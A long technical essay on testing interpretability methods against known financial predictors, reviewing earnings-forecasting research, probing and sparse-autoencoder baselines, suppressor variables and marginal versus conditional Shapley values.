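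Nissim and Penman (2001) took a different approach. They did not search for a forecasting formula but split profitability into parts by arithmetic:

Return on equity = return on operating assets + leverage × (return on operating assets − borrowing cost)

Return on operating assets = profit margin × sales per dollar of operating assets

Operating assets here are net of operating debts such as unpaid supplier bills, and the formula above leaves out some smaller terms. A firm with a 5% margin and sales of twice its operating assets earns 10% on those assets. If it owes 50 cents for every dollar of equity and pays 4% on the debt, its return on equity is 10% + 0.5 × (10% − 4%), or 13%. The formula is true by definition, so it cannot show which of its parts predict the future. To study that, Nissim and Penman sorted firms into ten groups by return on equity and tracked them for five years. The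 group averages moved towards a common value, with the highest and lowest groups moving fastest.

*What Can Analysts Learn from Artificial Intelligence about Fundamental Analysis?* (Binz, Schipper and Standridge, 2022) extended the earlier data, which covered 1963 to 1999, to 2019 and confirmed many of the findings. A company's financial ratios are related to its profitability at least ten years later, though the relationships weaken with time. Many of them are also curved, which a linear regression cannot capture.

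### What machine learning added

Since about 2012, US public companies have had to label the numbers in their annual reports, including those in footnotes, in a machine-readable format. Chen and colleagues used 8,149 of these reports. They took 4,627 standard items and recorded each item's current value, previous value and percentage change, which made 13,881 predictors.

They trained two kinds of model on Ou and Penman's target. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. For each test year from 2015 to 2018, they trained the models on data from two and three years earlier and chose the settings using data from the year just before the test year.

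They also reran the older approaches on the same years. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the probability that, given a random firm whose earnings rose and a random firm whose earnings fell, the model ranks the first one higher. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Predictors | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissim and Penman's 8 drivers, with their changes | 58.0% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
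| 65 of Ou and Penman's variables | 61.8% | 66.6% | 66.9% |
| 13,881 detailed predictors | – | 67.5% | 67.5% |

Letting the variables interact and have nonlinear effects adds about five percentage points, which is most of the gain over Ou and Penman. The 13,881 detailed predictors add less than one more point, which is not significant at the 5% level. Professional analysts scored 65.1% on the same task, so the models are good by the standards of the field.

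Between 61.9% and 67.5% of the forecasts were correct, depending on the method and on whether borderline cases were included. Predicting a fall in earnings for every firm in the full sample would have been right 56% of the time. The models forecast the level of earnings less accurately than a *random walk*, which assumes that next year's earnings will equal this year's. Their R² was about 5% or 6%, compared with 7.5% for the random walk.

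Binz and colleagues trained neural networks on Nissim and Penman's ratios to forecast profitability, and the networks beat the random walk, which predicts that next year's profitability will equal this year's. The networks' median error in forecasting return on equity was about 10% smaller than that of linear models, but only 1.2% smaller than that of the random walk. The ratios therefore carry information, but good accuracy on this task is weak evidence that a model uses anything on the textbook list besides current profitability.

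### Which predictors survive

Chen and colleagues measured each variable's importance by shuffling its values between firms, much as Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a variable. Most of the ten highest-scoring variables were measures of earnings, such as net income and earnings per share, so earnings, the oldest predictor, are still the best supported.

Tax items were the most important of the footnote variables. One is the valuation allowance, the part of a firm's future tax savings that its managers do not expect to use. A firm needs taxable profits to use these savings, so a large allowance indicates that managers expect weak profits. In the random forest, a higher allowance lowered the predicted probability of a rise, which agrees with earlier research on tax disclosures.

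The models agree less on individual variables. The random forest relied most on the previous year's operating income and gradient boosting on the previous year's retained earnings, though their AUCs on the full test set were nearly identical (67.52% and 67.54%). This is an example of the Rashomon effect, and it occurs in the field that is supposed to supply the known predictors. Binz and colleagues criticise the approach for this kind of result, arguing that double-entry bookkeeping ties accounting variables together so closely that removing one at a time often gives an uninterpretable answer.

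Chen and colleagues tested whether correlated variables distorted their ranking. They grouped variables with similar values, kept one at random from each group and retrained the models. This removed 4,888 variables, about a third of the total, and the AUC fell by less than half a percentage point. When they gave every variable the importance of its group's representative, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.93 for the random forest and 0.80 for gradient boosting. They conclude that correlated variables probably did not affect the ranking much. That may be right for groups of variables, but the experiment also shows that removing many individual variables can have little effect on a model's AUC.

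In *Improving Earnings Predictions and Abnormal Returns with Machine Learning*, Hunt, Myers and Myers (2022) found that a random forest predicted the direction of earnings changes significantly better than the type of regression Ou and Penman used. Their models selected different variables for high-tech firms and manufacturers, but this did not improve the predictions.

Premise 1 is therefore well supported for broad groups of predictors. Recent profitability predicts future profitability, unusually high or low profitability tends to move back towards the average, and weak profits, low liquidity and heavy debt precede bankruptcy. The premise has much less support for particular ratios or their order of importance. A fair answer key would accept any good measure from the right group, but that would make the test easier to pass without examining the model.

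### Predictors of stock returns

Studies of stock returns often use the same ratios, but their results are easy to misapply to an earnings model. Share prices already reflect much of what investors expect, so a variable must contain information that the price does not yet reflect to predict returns. A variable can therefore predict earnings well and still be useless for predicting returns.

Piotroski (2000), in *Value Investing*, studied returns on shares that were cheap relative to the book value of the firm. The sample consists of 14,043 annual observations from 1976 to 1996. Each firm gets one point for each of nine signals:

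- Profitability: net income is positive, operating cash flow is positive, return on assets has risen, and cash flow exceeds net income.
- Debt and liquidity: long-term debt has fallen relative to assets, current assets have risen relative to current liabilities, and the firm has issued no new shares.
- Efficiency: gross margin has risen, and sales have risen relative to assets.

Piotroski designed his score to pick shares, but it also has some value for predicting earnings and failure. Firms that scored 8 or 9 returned 13.4 percentage points more than the market over the following year, and firms that scored 0 or 1 returned 9.6 percentage points less. Most firms fall between these extremes, and across the whole sample the correlation between the score and the following year's return is only 0.12. Piotroski also found that firms with weak scores later had lower earnings and were five times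 more likely to leave the stock exchange because of poor performance.

The signals apply to a particular population of firms. Piotroski notes that more debt can in theory be a good or a bad sign, and treats it as bad because most firms in the sample were in some financial distress. An interpretability method that found that more debt was a good sign in a model of healthy firms would not necessarily be wrong.

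Bird and Gerlach object that Piotroski chose the nine signals using the same data on which he tested them. Piotroski says he took them from earlier professional and academic articles, which would be a milder problem. But some of those articles appeared in the 1990s and probably used data from the same years as his test, so the test was not fully independent.

Goslin and colleagues built one model to predict earnings and another to predict returns from the same New Zealand accounts. The ratio of pre-tax profit to sales has a weight of −1.95 in the earnings model and +3.09 in the returns model. An answer key based on the wrong target could therefore include the right variable but give it the wrong sign.

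### How stable the knowledge is

Return predictors tend to weaken after publication. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) found that returns from trading on 97 published predictors were 26% lower outside the original sample period and 58% lower after publication. The 26% decline is an upper estimate of how much of the original result was due to luck or selective searching. The additional decline after publication suggests that investors traded on the research, which moved prices until much of the opportunity was gone.

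Attempts to trade on Ou and Penman's earnings forecasts had a similar history. Ou and Penman reported a return of 14.53% above the market over 24 months from buying shares with a high Pr and selling those with a low one. According to Goslin and colleagues, when Holthausen and Larcker repeated the strategy in 1992, it returned between 2.23% and 3.74% and was profitable only in the earlier of two periods. A later British study, however, found a return of 17.38%. More recently, Hunt and colleagues found that Ou and Penman's type of regression still predicts earnings changes well, but that trading on its predictions earns only slightly more than a normal benchmark return.

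One would expect this difference, because buying a firm's shares raises their price and so removes the opportunity to profit, but does little to change the firm's earnings next year. Decay in return predictors is therefore poor evidence against the earnings predictors that the accounting proposal needs.

Earnings and bankruptcy predictors can change for other reasons. Altman reports that the average Z-score of US industrial firms rose from between 4 and 5 in 1970–1995 to almost 10 in 1999, though the median barely changed. The average rose mostly because share prices rose sharply, and the market value of shares is part of X4. A cut-off learned in one decade can therefore mean something different in the next, even if the ratio still predicts failure.

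Predictors look more stable over short periods. Chen and colleagues found that their variables' importance scores correlated at 0.98 from one test year to the next in the random forest, and at 0.75 to 0.85 in gradient boosting. However, the models for consecutive test years share one of their two years of training data, and the sample covers only 2012 to 2018, which is too short to show whether the predictors would still work after a change in accounting rules or during a deep recession.

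### Language models and memorised outcomes

All the models described so far use only numbers. A language model can also forecast a firm's earnings from its accounts without being trained for that task. Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024), in *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4, using standardised accounts with identifying details removed.

Nikolaev withdrew the paper from the preprint server arXiv on 20 February 2025. A policy brief by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev based on the research is also offline. Its publisher withdrew it for revision at the author's request and expects to repost it, but the notice does not describe the problem. An earlier version of the paper is still available, but its accuracy figures should not count as evidence for or against language models while the work is withdrawn.

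Another difficulty with these experiments is that the model may already have been trained on the answers. Suppose a researcher gives a firm's 2018 accounts to a language model whose training text runs to 2023, and asks whether earnings rose the following year. The training text may include news reports of the firm's 2019 results, so the model could answer correctly by matching the accounts to the firm and reproducing its reported results, without using any ratio to forecast.

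Removing a firm's name makes it harder for a language model to recognize the firm, but a large firm's exact sales, debt and inventory may still identify it. The accounts may also reveal the year, and the model may have learned that a recession followed. Rounding the figures or replacing them with ratios removes some of these clues. The cleanest test uses only results published after the model's training text ends, so researchers must collect new results for each newer model. Chen and colleagues' tree models avoid the problem because they learn only from accounts and outcomes that came before the test year.

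If the model has memorised outcomes, premise 2 is false even if premise 1 is true, because the model would be accurate without using the established predictors. A sound interpretability method would then fail the test, because it would report the features the model uses to identify the firm.

Language models are trained on finance textbooks as well as news, so a model asked to explain its forecast can list Altman's ratios whether or not they affected the forecast. The explanation would be plausible, but its agreement with the literature would be no evidence that it was faithful.

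## Information a model holds and information it uses

Even a small network trained only on accounts can hold information that does not affect its output. Premise 3 defines a sound method as one that reports what the model uses, but some interpretability methods detect only that the model holds information, whether or not it uses it.

Information is *encoded* in an internal state if a probe can read it out of that state. It is *used* there if changing it in that state changes the output. Suppose one layer of the earnings network has two units, h1 holding cash flow and h2 holding inventory, and the next step is

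output = σ(2 · h1 + 0 · h2)

where σ turns any number into a probability. A probe can read inventory perfectly from h2, yet doubling h2 leaves the output unchanged.

### Why a probe can find what the model ignores

Neural networks often hold information they don't use. Before training, each of the 64 numbers in a layer's state is a random mixture of the ten lines of the accounts. These mixtures are usually more than enough to recover the ten original numbers, so a probe can read inventory from an untrained network, and training may leave that information in place. Many large networks also have connections that copy each layer's state forward, which keeps early information readable in later layers that don't use it.

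Correlation produces the same result. If a state holds receivables but not inventory, and the two have a correlation of 0.95, a linear probe for inventory will have an R² of 0.95², or about 0.90.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this with language networks trained on tasks that either did or did not require a grammatical property, such as verb tense. When the networks learned everything from the task itself, probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

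Information may also be readable at one depth and influential at another. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) had the language model Llama-3.3-70B play both speakers in 28 conversations about planning research. Each speaker had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, but never stated it. They used probes to predict the partner's level from the model's state just before its next turn. Accuracy peaked at 79% in layer 8 of 80, compared with 25% for guessing, and fell almost to chance by layer 40.

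To test whether a model uses information about a speaker's expertise, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of conversations that differed only in that expertise. They added the difference between the model's internal states for the two conversations to its state for one of them. They measured the effect with a readout at the last layer, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch. The effect was 0.01 when they added the difference at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36. These values are not very reliable, because the readout was a probe for expertise at a depth where such probes barely beat guessing. However, adding the difference at late layers also changed about a third of the model's five most likely next words, while adding it at layer 8 changed almost none. The evidence comes from a single model and a small set of conversations.

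### Baselines for probes and SAEs

A probe may also learn to do the task itself instead of finding the answer in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a null baseline for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes read the part of speech of each word from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same type of probe to predict it. Random tags follow no linguistic rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

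| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large neural probe can memorise almost anything. Comparing against the baseline can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

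Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probes in 2026, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure's assumption that a representation cannot contain the answers to a random task. A representation that identifies the word contains everything needed to look up its random tag, so a high score on the control task is not necessarily due to the probe.

SAEs also need null baselines. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature with a standard method, in which a language model describes the feature from texts that activate it and a test measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active in other texts. In many settings, especially with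 larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. When they replaced the words with random noise, the scores fell to near chance. The scores therefore seem to reflect structure in the text that even an untrained network passes on.

The trained models did differ from the random networks on one measure. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, while features in the random networks mostly tracked one word or a few.

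Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the dictionary of directions, *D*, at random values and trained only the rest. Their baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits the model's output through the features. The mildest baseline is only partly random. Each direction can move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays above 0.8, so a direction of length 1 can have a learned component of length up to 0.6. Still, good scores on these tests do not show that an SAE has found the model's own features.

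The same check would take little compute for the earnings network. If an SAE trained on an untrained copy of the network also produces a feature that looks like "inventory build-up", finding that feature in the trained network is no evidence about what the network learned.

### Implied volatility as a test case

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* comes close to the accounting proposal, because it tests SAEs on forecasting *implied volatility*, a financial task with quantities already known in the field. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, by a certain date. Options are worth more when the asset's price is likely to move more, so traders can use a standard pricing formula to work backwards from an option's price to the volatility it implies.

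*Moneyness* compares the strike with the asset's current price. Researchers often arrange implied volatilities on a grid of moneyness and time to expiry, as *Latent Flow Matching for Arbitrage-Aware Implied Volatility Surface Generation* (2026) does for options on the S&P 500. The table gives invented figures for a fund that trades at $500.

| Strike | Moneyness | Implied volatility |
|---|---|---|
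| $450 | 0.9 | 22% |
| $500 | 1.0 | 16% |
| $550 | 1.1 | 14% |

*Skew* is the difference between low and high strikes, here 8 percentage points. It is usually positive for share indexes because investors pay extra for protection against a crash. *Curvature* measures how much the line bends. Here the average of the two ends is 18%, 2 points above the middle.

The study trained a small neural network to forecast implied volatility for options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, using detailed price quotes from 45 trading sessions. It specified descriptors in advance and checked whether SAE features matched them. The standard procedure, which looks for features that correlate with a descriptor, keeps the matches that recur across random seeds, and patches them, produced five families of concepts. Linear probes on the SAE's feature values also recovered four descriptors, with R² between 0.27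 and 0.49 on held-out data.

Almost any change to an internal state moves the output a little, so the study added a null baseline, *matched-random patching*, which compares the effect of patching a chosen feature with that of patching randomly chosen ones. For example, if patching a moneyness feature moved the forecast by 0.90 points and patching a random feature moved it by 0.20, the ratio of the two effects would be 4.5. The study also patched pairs of features to look for interactions and compared them with 300 random pairs.

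| Descriptor | Stable family across seeds | Recovered by probes | Beats random patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moneyness | Yes | – | Yes, 4.49 times baseline (p < 0.001) |
| Past skew | Yes | Yes | Only together with moneyness (p = 0.030) |
| Past curvature | Yes | Yes | No |
| Current price of the fund | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interest rates | Yes | No | No |
| Past at-the-money volatility | No | Yes | – |

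All five stable families are standard quantities in option pricing. The SAE would therefore have passed on all five if the researchers had scored it against a textbook, as in the accounting proposal, but only moneyness passed the patching test on its own.

### What a failed patch can mean

Any information that affects the output through a layer must be encoded in that layer in some form, so the study's conclusion that the concepts an SAE encodes and the concepts a model uses are "distinct populations" is too strong. Moneyness belongs to both groups, and past skew may too. Skew describes how volatility changes with the strike, so it should matter mainly in combination with moneyness, and that is the only interaction that passed. The evidence for it is thin, though. Five families make ten pairs, and if the study tested all of them, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or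 lower about a quarter of the time.

The claim that the network does not use the other concepts rests on failed patches, and a patch can fail even when a network uses the concept.

A concept may be spread over several features. Suppose that five features each carry a fifth of the information about curvature, and that patching any one of them moves the forecast by 0.15 points, while patching a random feature moves it by 0.20. Each of the five would fail the test, though patching them all together might move the forecast by 0.75. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar case in a physics model that estimates its own error. The researchers trained four SAEs from different random seeds. Removing one feature had an effect above their threshold in only one SAE, but removing the whole family of related features lowered the predicted error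 by between 0.085 and 0.093 in all four. Quantities such as skew and price seem likely to be spread over several features because they vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point to growing evidence that many concepts lie along curved surfaces rather than single directions.

The network may also hold a second copy of the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd. On this task and one about permutations, removing the direction that a probe had used to read the answer reduced the networks' accuracy by less than 5%. A new probe fitted to the altered states recovered the answer as accurately as before. The networks may therefore still have needed the information, although researchers often take such a small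 loss to mean that a network does not. For example, if a state stores the answer twice, as (y, y), deleting the first copy leaves the second intact.

Jiang then removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat guessing or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. The networks lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of the ten combinations of these two tasks and five architectures. Removing the same number of random directions reduced that accuracy by at most 4%. So most of the information that had seemed unused was essential.

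In one training run, by contrast, the network still solved the task after 23 removals, when a new probe did no better than chance. This is much better evidence that a network does not use the information a probe can read from a layer, although a nonlinear copy of that information could have survived.

The volatility network is small, and if it has no connections that skip layers, everything it uses must pass through each layer. Any second copy of the information would then be in other SAE features or in the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The choice of what to remove also matters in larger models. In models of cells, removing whole attention heads had no effect on behaviour, but *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found specific effects from removing single SAE features.

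Patches also differ in size, and a larger effect may only reflect a larger change to the state. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) therefore rescales patches before comparing them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares each removal with a random disturbance of the same size in the same place. Patch size is a particular problem for the volatility study because moneyness varies widely between options, while interest rates usually move little in 45 sessions. If a patch replaces a feature's value with its value from another case, an interest-rate feature will get nearly the same number back, and the forecast will hardly change even if the network uses interest rates heavily.

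Another reason for doubt is that past volatilities help predict the outcome. *Compiling and forecasting implied volatility surfaces via survey sampling* (2026) trained a different network on prices and technical indicators without past implied volatilities, and that network did no better than a forecast of no change. If the same is true of the SPY data, an accurate network must be using past volatilities in some form. Retraining the SPY network without them and comparing its accuracy would test this.

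Results from a single SAE are also unreliable. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) found that changing only an SAE's random seed moved its score on a steering test by up to 18.4 percentage points. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that only 29% of the features in one SAE closely matched those in another trained on ten times as much data. Keeping only the features that recur across seeds is therefore a useful filter, but a feature can recur because the data contain a strong pattern, whether or not the network uses it.

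The volatility study is good evidence that correlation and probing can lead researchers to claim more about a network's computation than they have shown, but it is weak evidence that this network ignores skew, curvature, price or interest rates. When a descriptor is one of the network's inputs, changing that input would be a simpler test of whether the network uses it.

### SAEs in other finance studies

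In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2026), Chen, Didisheim and colleagues applied an existing SAE to Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. They labeled 7,278 of the SAE's 131,072 features using texts they generated about 46 economic topics. Each label records which topic activates a feature, so it is evidence about what the model encodes.

They then gave the model *Wall Street Journal* articles and asked whether each would raise or lower 14 economic variables. For every feature they multiplied its activation *z* by its gradient *g*, the rate at which the log-odds of answering "increase" over "decrease" change with *z*:

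contribution = Σ *z* · *g*

The sum runs over the words, or parts of words, in the article. A feature with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 at one position contributes 0.6 there. For forecasts of business investment, corporate finance topics made up 61% of the total size of the contributions. This is only approximate evidence of what the model uses, because a gradient describes small changes and removing a feature is a large one. The model's ratings of the topics agreed only partly with these contributions, and for four of the variables the correlation was not statistically significant.

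Chen, Didisheim and colleagues also steered the model. Raising the activation of a feature linked to risk aversion gradually increased the probability that the model would choose US government bonds over a share fund. This shows that changing the feature can change the output, but not that the model relies on the feature when nobody intervenes. They mainly compared steering with instructions in the prompt, rather than with equally strong pushes along random features. The random-feature control can matter, because in the astronomical model random pushes scored 13.4% on the steering test at the standard strength but 48% at high strengths.

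In a final experiment, a separate logistic regression predicted share returns from the SAE features of news alerts. A portfolio based on its predictions had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 5.22, compared with 3.67 for a regression on Gemma's ordinary internal states. The result shows that the features contain information that predicts returns, but because Gemma makes no forecast here, it doesn't show whether Gemma uses that information.

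Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the same kind of evidence for earnings in *SAE-FiRE*. They predicted whether a firm's next earnings would be well above or well below analysts' forecasts. They ran transcripts of calls between executives and investors through Gemma 2, added up each SAE feature's activation over the whole transcript, selected the features that best separated the two outcomes, and trained a logistic regression on those. With 1,500 features from the smaller of two Gemma models, the AUC was 0.657, compared with 0.628 for a regression on the model's final internal state and 0.642 for a neural network on all of the about 16,000 SAE features.

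The selected features help to predict earnings surprises, but Zhang and colleagues never ask Gemma for a forecast, so the scores are not evidence of what information Gemma would use to make one. Gemma may also have memorised some of the predictive information, since the test calls date from 2014 and Gemma 2 was released a decade later.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025) applies similar tools to trading, sentiment and bias in language models. None of these finance studies trains a model on accounting ratios and checks whether an interpretability method identifies the ratios the model uses.

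## How confounded features distort the test

A study that tested an interpretability method on company accounts would have to deal with correlated financial ratios. A *confounded feature* is a variable whose link to the outcome, or to the model's output, is hard to separate from that of a correlated variable. Company accounts contain several kinds, some of which make a sound method fail the test while others let an unsound one pass.

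### Common causes, proxies and identities

Two variables can move together because a third affects both. Suppose that 2% of large firms and 10% of small firms fail each year, that 80% of large firms but only 20% of small ones hire a famous auditor, and that the auditor makes no difference to survival. In a sample with equal numbers of large and small firms, 3.6% of the famous auditor's clients fail, against 8.4% of the rest. A model that receives the auditor's name but not the firm's size will use the name. A sound interpretability method will report that it does, and this report won't match a textbook that lists size as the predictor. Industry can also make two variables move together. For example, supermarkets have both thin margins and few unpaid customer bills.

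A *proxy* predicts the outcome because it tracks an established predictor. Interest paid is a proxy for debt because a firm that pays $5 million at a rate of 5% owes about $100 million. Firms borrow at different rates, so the match is imperfect, and enough data would show which of the two predicts the outcome better. The two predictors with a correlation of 0.95 were related in this way, and models with nearly equal accuracy relied on different inputs.

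With *exact redundancy*, more data does not help. Accountants often split return on equity like this:

Return on equity = profit margin × asset turnover × leverage

Turnover is sales over total assets, and leverage here is total assets over equity. A firm with a margin of 5%, a turnover of 1.2 and leverage of 2 has a return on equity of 5% × 1.2 × 2 = 12%. A model that receives all four numbers can use the 12% alone, multiply the other three, or average the two results. All three methods give the same forecast for any given firm. A model can also be just as accurate without any one of the four inputs, so accuracy cannot prove that a model uses margin.

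### Suppressors

A *suppressor* has no correlation with the outcome, but the best model must include it. Let *s* be a firm's recurring profit and *d* its one-off gains, such as the proceeds of selling a factory. The two are independent and each have variance 1. The accounts show x1 = s + d (reported profit) and x2 = d (one-off gains), and next year's profit is y = s.

On its own, reported profit has an R² of 0.5. One-off gains on their own have an R² of 0. Together they forecast perfectly, because

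x1 − x2 = s + d − d = y

The best model must therefore use x2. If a list of established predictors omits one-off gains, and the test counts unlisted variables as errors, it penalizes a method for correctly reporting that the model uses x2.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* in which sensor x1 picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and sensor x2 picks up only the heartbeat. The sensor that looks useless matters even more in their second example. The first sensor has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition the model should detect, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear model reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the second sensor twice the weight of the first. They worry that a surgeon could use such weights to decide where to cut.

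Established lists of predictors may be especially likely to omit suppressors. Ou and Penman first tested each accounting variable separately, which would normally discard a pure suppressor. Altman did not screen variables this way, and his ratio of sales to assets, which helped only alongside his other ratios, at least behaves like a suppressor.

*Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research* calls the zero-correlation case classical suppression. It also describes negative suppression, in which a variable's weight has the opposite sign to its correlation with the outcome. Negative suppression would also affect a test that scores signs.

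We don't yet know how common strong suppressors are. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that various methods assigned importance to them in simulated data, but notes that their effect in practice is hard to estimate and may differ a lot between fields.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what popular methods report in a two-variable problem of this type. Gradients, permutation importance, partial dependence plots, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all assign importance to the suppressor. A few methods assign it exactly zero, including Pattern, which scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the profit example, the output equals s, so Pattern gives reported profit a score of 1 and one-off gains a score of 0.

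Wilming and colleagues count the zero as correct because they require an important feature to have a statistical association with the outcome. Their ground truth describes the predictive structure of the data. The zero is wrong if the ground truth is instead the model's computation. Shuffling one-off gains between firms raises the model's squared error from 0 to 2 (shuffling reported profit raises it to 4), so a method that gives one-off gains zero has missed an input on which the model's accuracy depends.

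If a firm sells another factory for a gain of 3, both x1 and x2 rise by 3 and the forecast stays the same, but if someone edits only x2 in the data file, the forecast falls by 3. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, take such cases as a reason to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. They give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute, or it may be subtracting the attribute's influence from another input so that the output does not depend on it. An auditor would want to know which, but cannot tell from the weight alone.

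Either way the model uses the attribute, since editing it alone changes the output.

### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP is based on Shapley values, which average what an input adds to the prediction over every order in which the inputs could become known. Calculating them requires choosing values to stand in for the inputs that are still unknown. The *marginal* version takes these values from randomly chosen firms, while the *conditional* version takes them from firms that match the firm being explained on the known inputs.

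The choice matters when inputs are correlated. Take a model f = x2, which never reads x1, and let both inputs be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. For a firm with x1 = x2 = 1, the expected outputs are:

| Inputs known | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 0 | 0.95 |
| x2 only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The credit for x1 is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds after x2:

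Marginal: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Conditional: ½(0.95 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.475

So the conditional version gives nearly half the credit to an input that the model ignores. The rest, 0.525, goes to x2.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues from a similar example that the conditional version is wrong. Its reasoning is that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the features affect one another in the world. Measuring an input's effect therefore means setting that input by hand without changing the others, as the marginal version does. The original SHAP paper defined its scores by the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation because it is easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version should have been the definition.

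Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice depends on the question. Someone refused a loan, for example, wants to know about the bank's model. The researchers trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a lending website, and set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was guaranteed and illustrates the definition of the marginal Shapley value more than it tests it, because in a linear model that value is the change in the prediction when a feature moves to its average.

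A biologist studying which genes affect a drug response is less interested in any one model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a type of linear model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it assigned importance to correlated genes that the model had left out. Conditional rankings can also help detect bias, since a model may rely indirectly on a sensitive variable that its designers excluded.

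The conditional version can mislead even for questions about the data. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 points to diabetes if the patient ate nothing, but 100 grams of carbohydrate would fully explain it. Carbohydrate is therefore a suppressor and gets a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes, although the two are independent.

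Scoring each variable on its own would avoid this error but miss variables that matter only in combination. If two inputs are each +1 or −1 at random and the outcome is their product, neither input predicts the outcome alone, but together they predict it perfectly. Martin and Haufe make this point with inputs of 0 and 1, but their example fails because each input then predicts the product on its own. They propose a third version of Shapley values that removes the false link between breakfast and diabetes, but it requires a causal diagram, which accounting researchers rarely have.

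An interpretability method is meant to report the model's computation, so Janzing and colleagues have the better target for testing one. The accounting test would often reward the conditional version instead. If the textbooks list x1 but the model has learned to use x2, the conditional version passes because it credits x1, while the marginal version fails because it correctly gives x1 no credit.

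### Impossible accounts

The marginal version also has a weakness. It feeds the model combinations of inputs that may never occur, and in accounting many combinations are impossible because individual assets must add up to total assets, which must equal liabilities plus equity. The table shows an invented firm (in millions of dollars) and three ways to raise its inventory by 40.

| Entry | As filed | Inventory changed alone | Bought with cash | Bought on credit |
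|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Inventory | 50 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Other assets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total assets | 200 | 200 | 200 | 240 |
| Liabilities | 120 | 120 | 120 | 160 |
| Equity | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

When inventory changes alone, the assets add up to 240 but the recorded total is still 200. No firm could file these accounts, so the training data contain nothing like them. Permutation importance, partial dependence plots, LIME and marginal SHAP all depend on the model's output for such cases.

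Training does little to determine that output. Let *f* be any forecasting model, and define another as

g = f + k · (cash + inventory + other assets − total assets)

On every real balance sheet the bracket is zero, so *f* and *g* make identical forecasts whatever *k* is. When only inventory changes, the bracket is 40 and the two outputs differ by 40*k*. The measured importance of inventory can therefore take almost any value without changing a real firm's forecast. Accuracy doesn't limit *k*, which depends instead on factors such as the random starting weights and any penalty on large weights.

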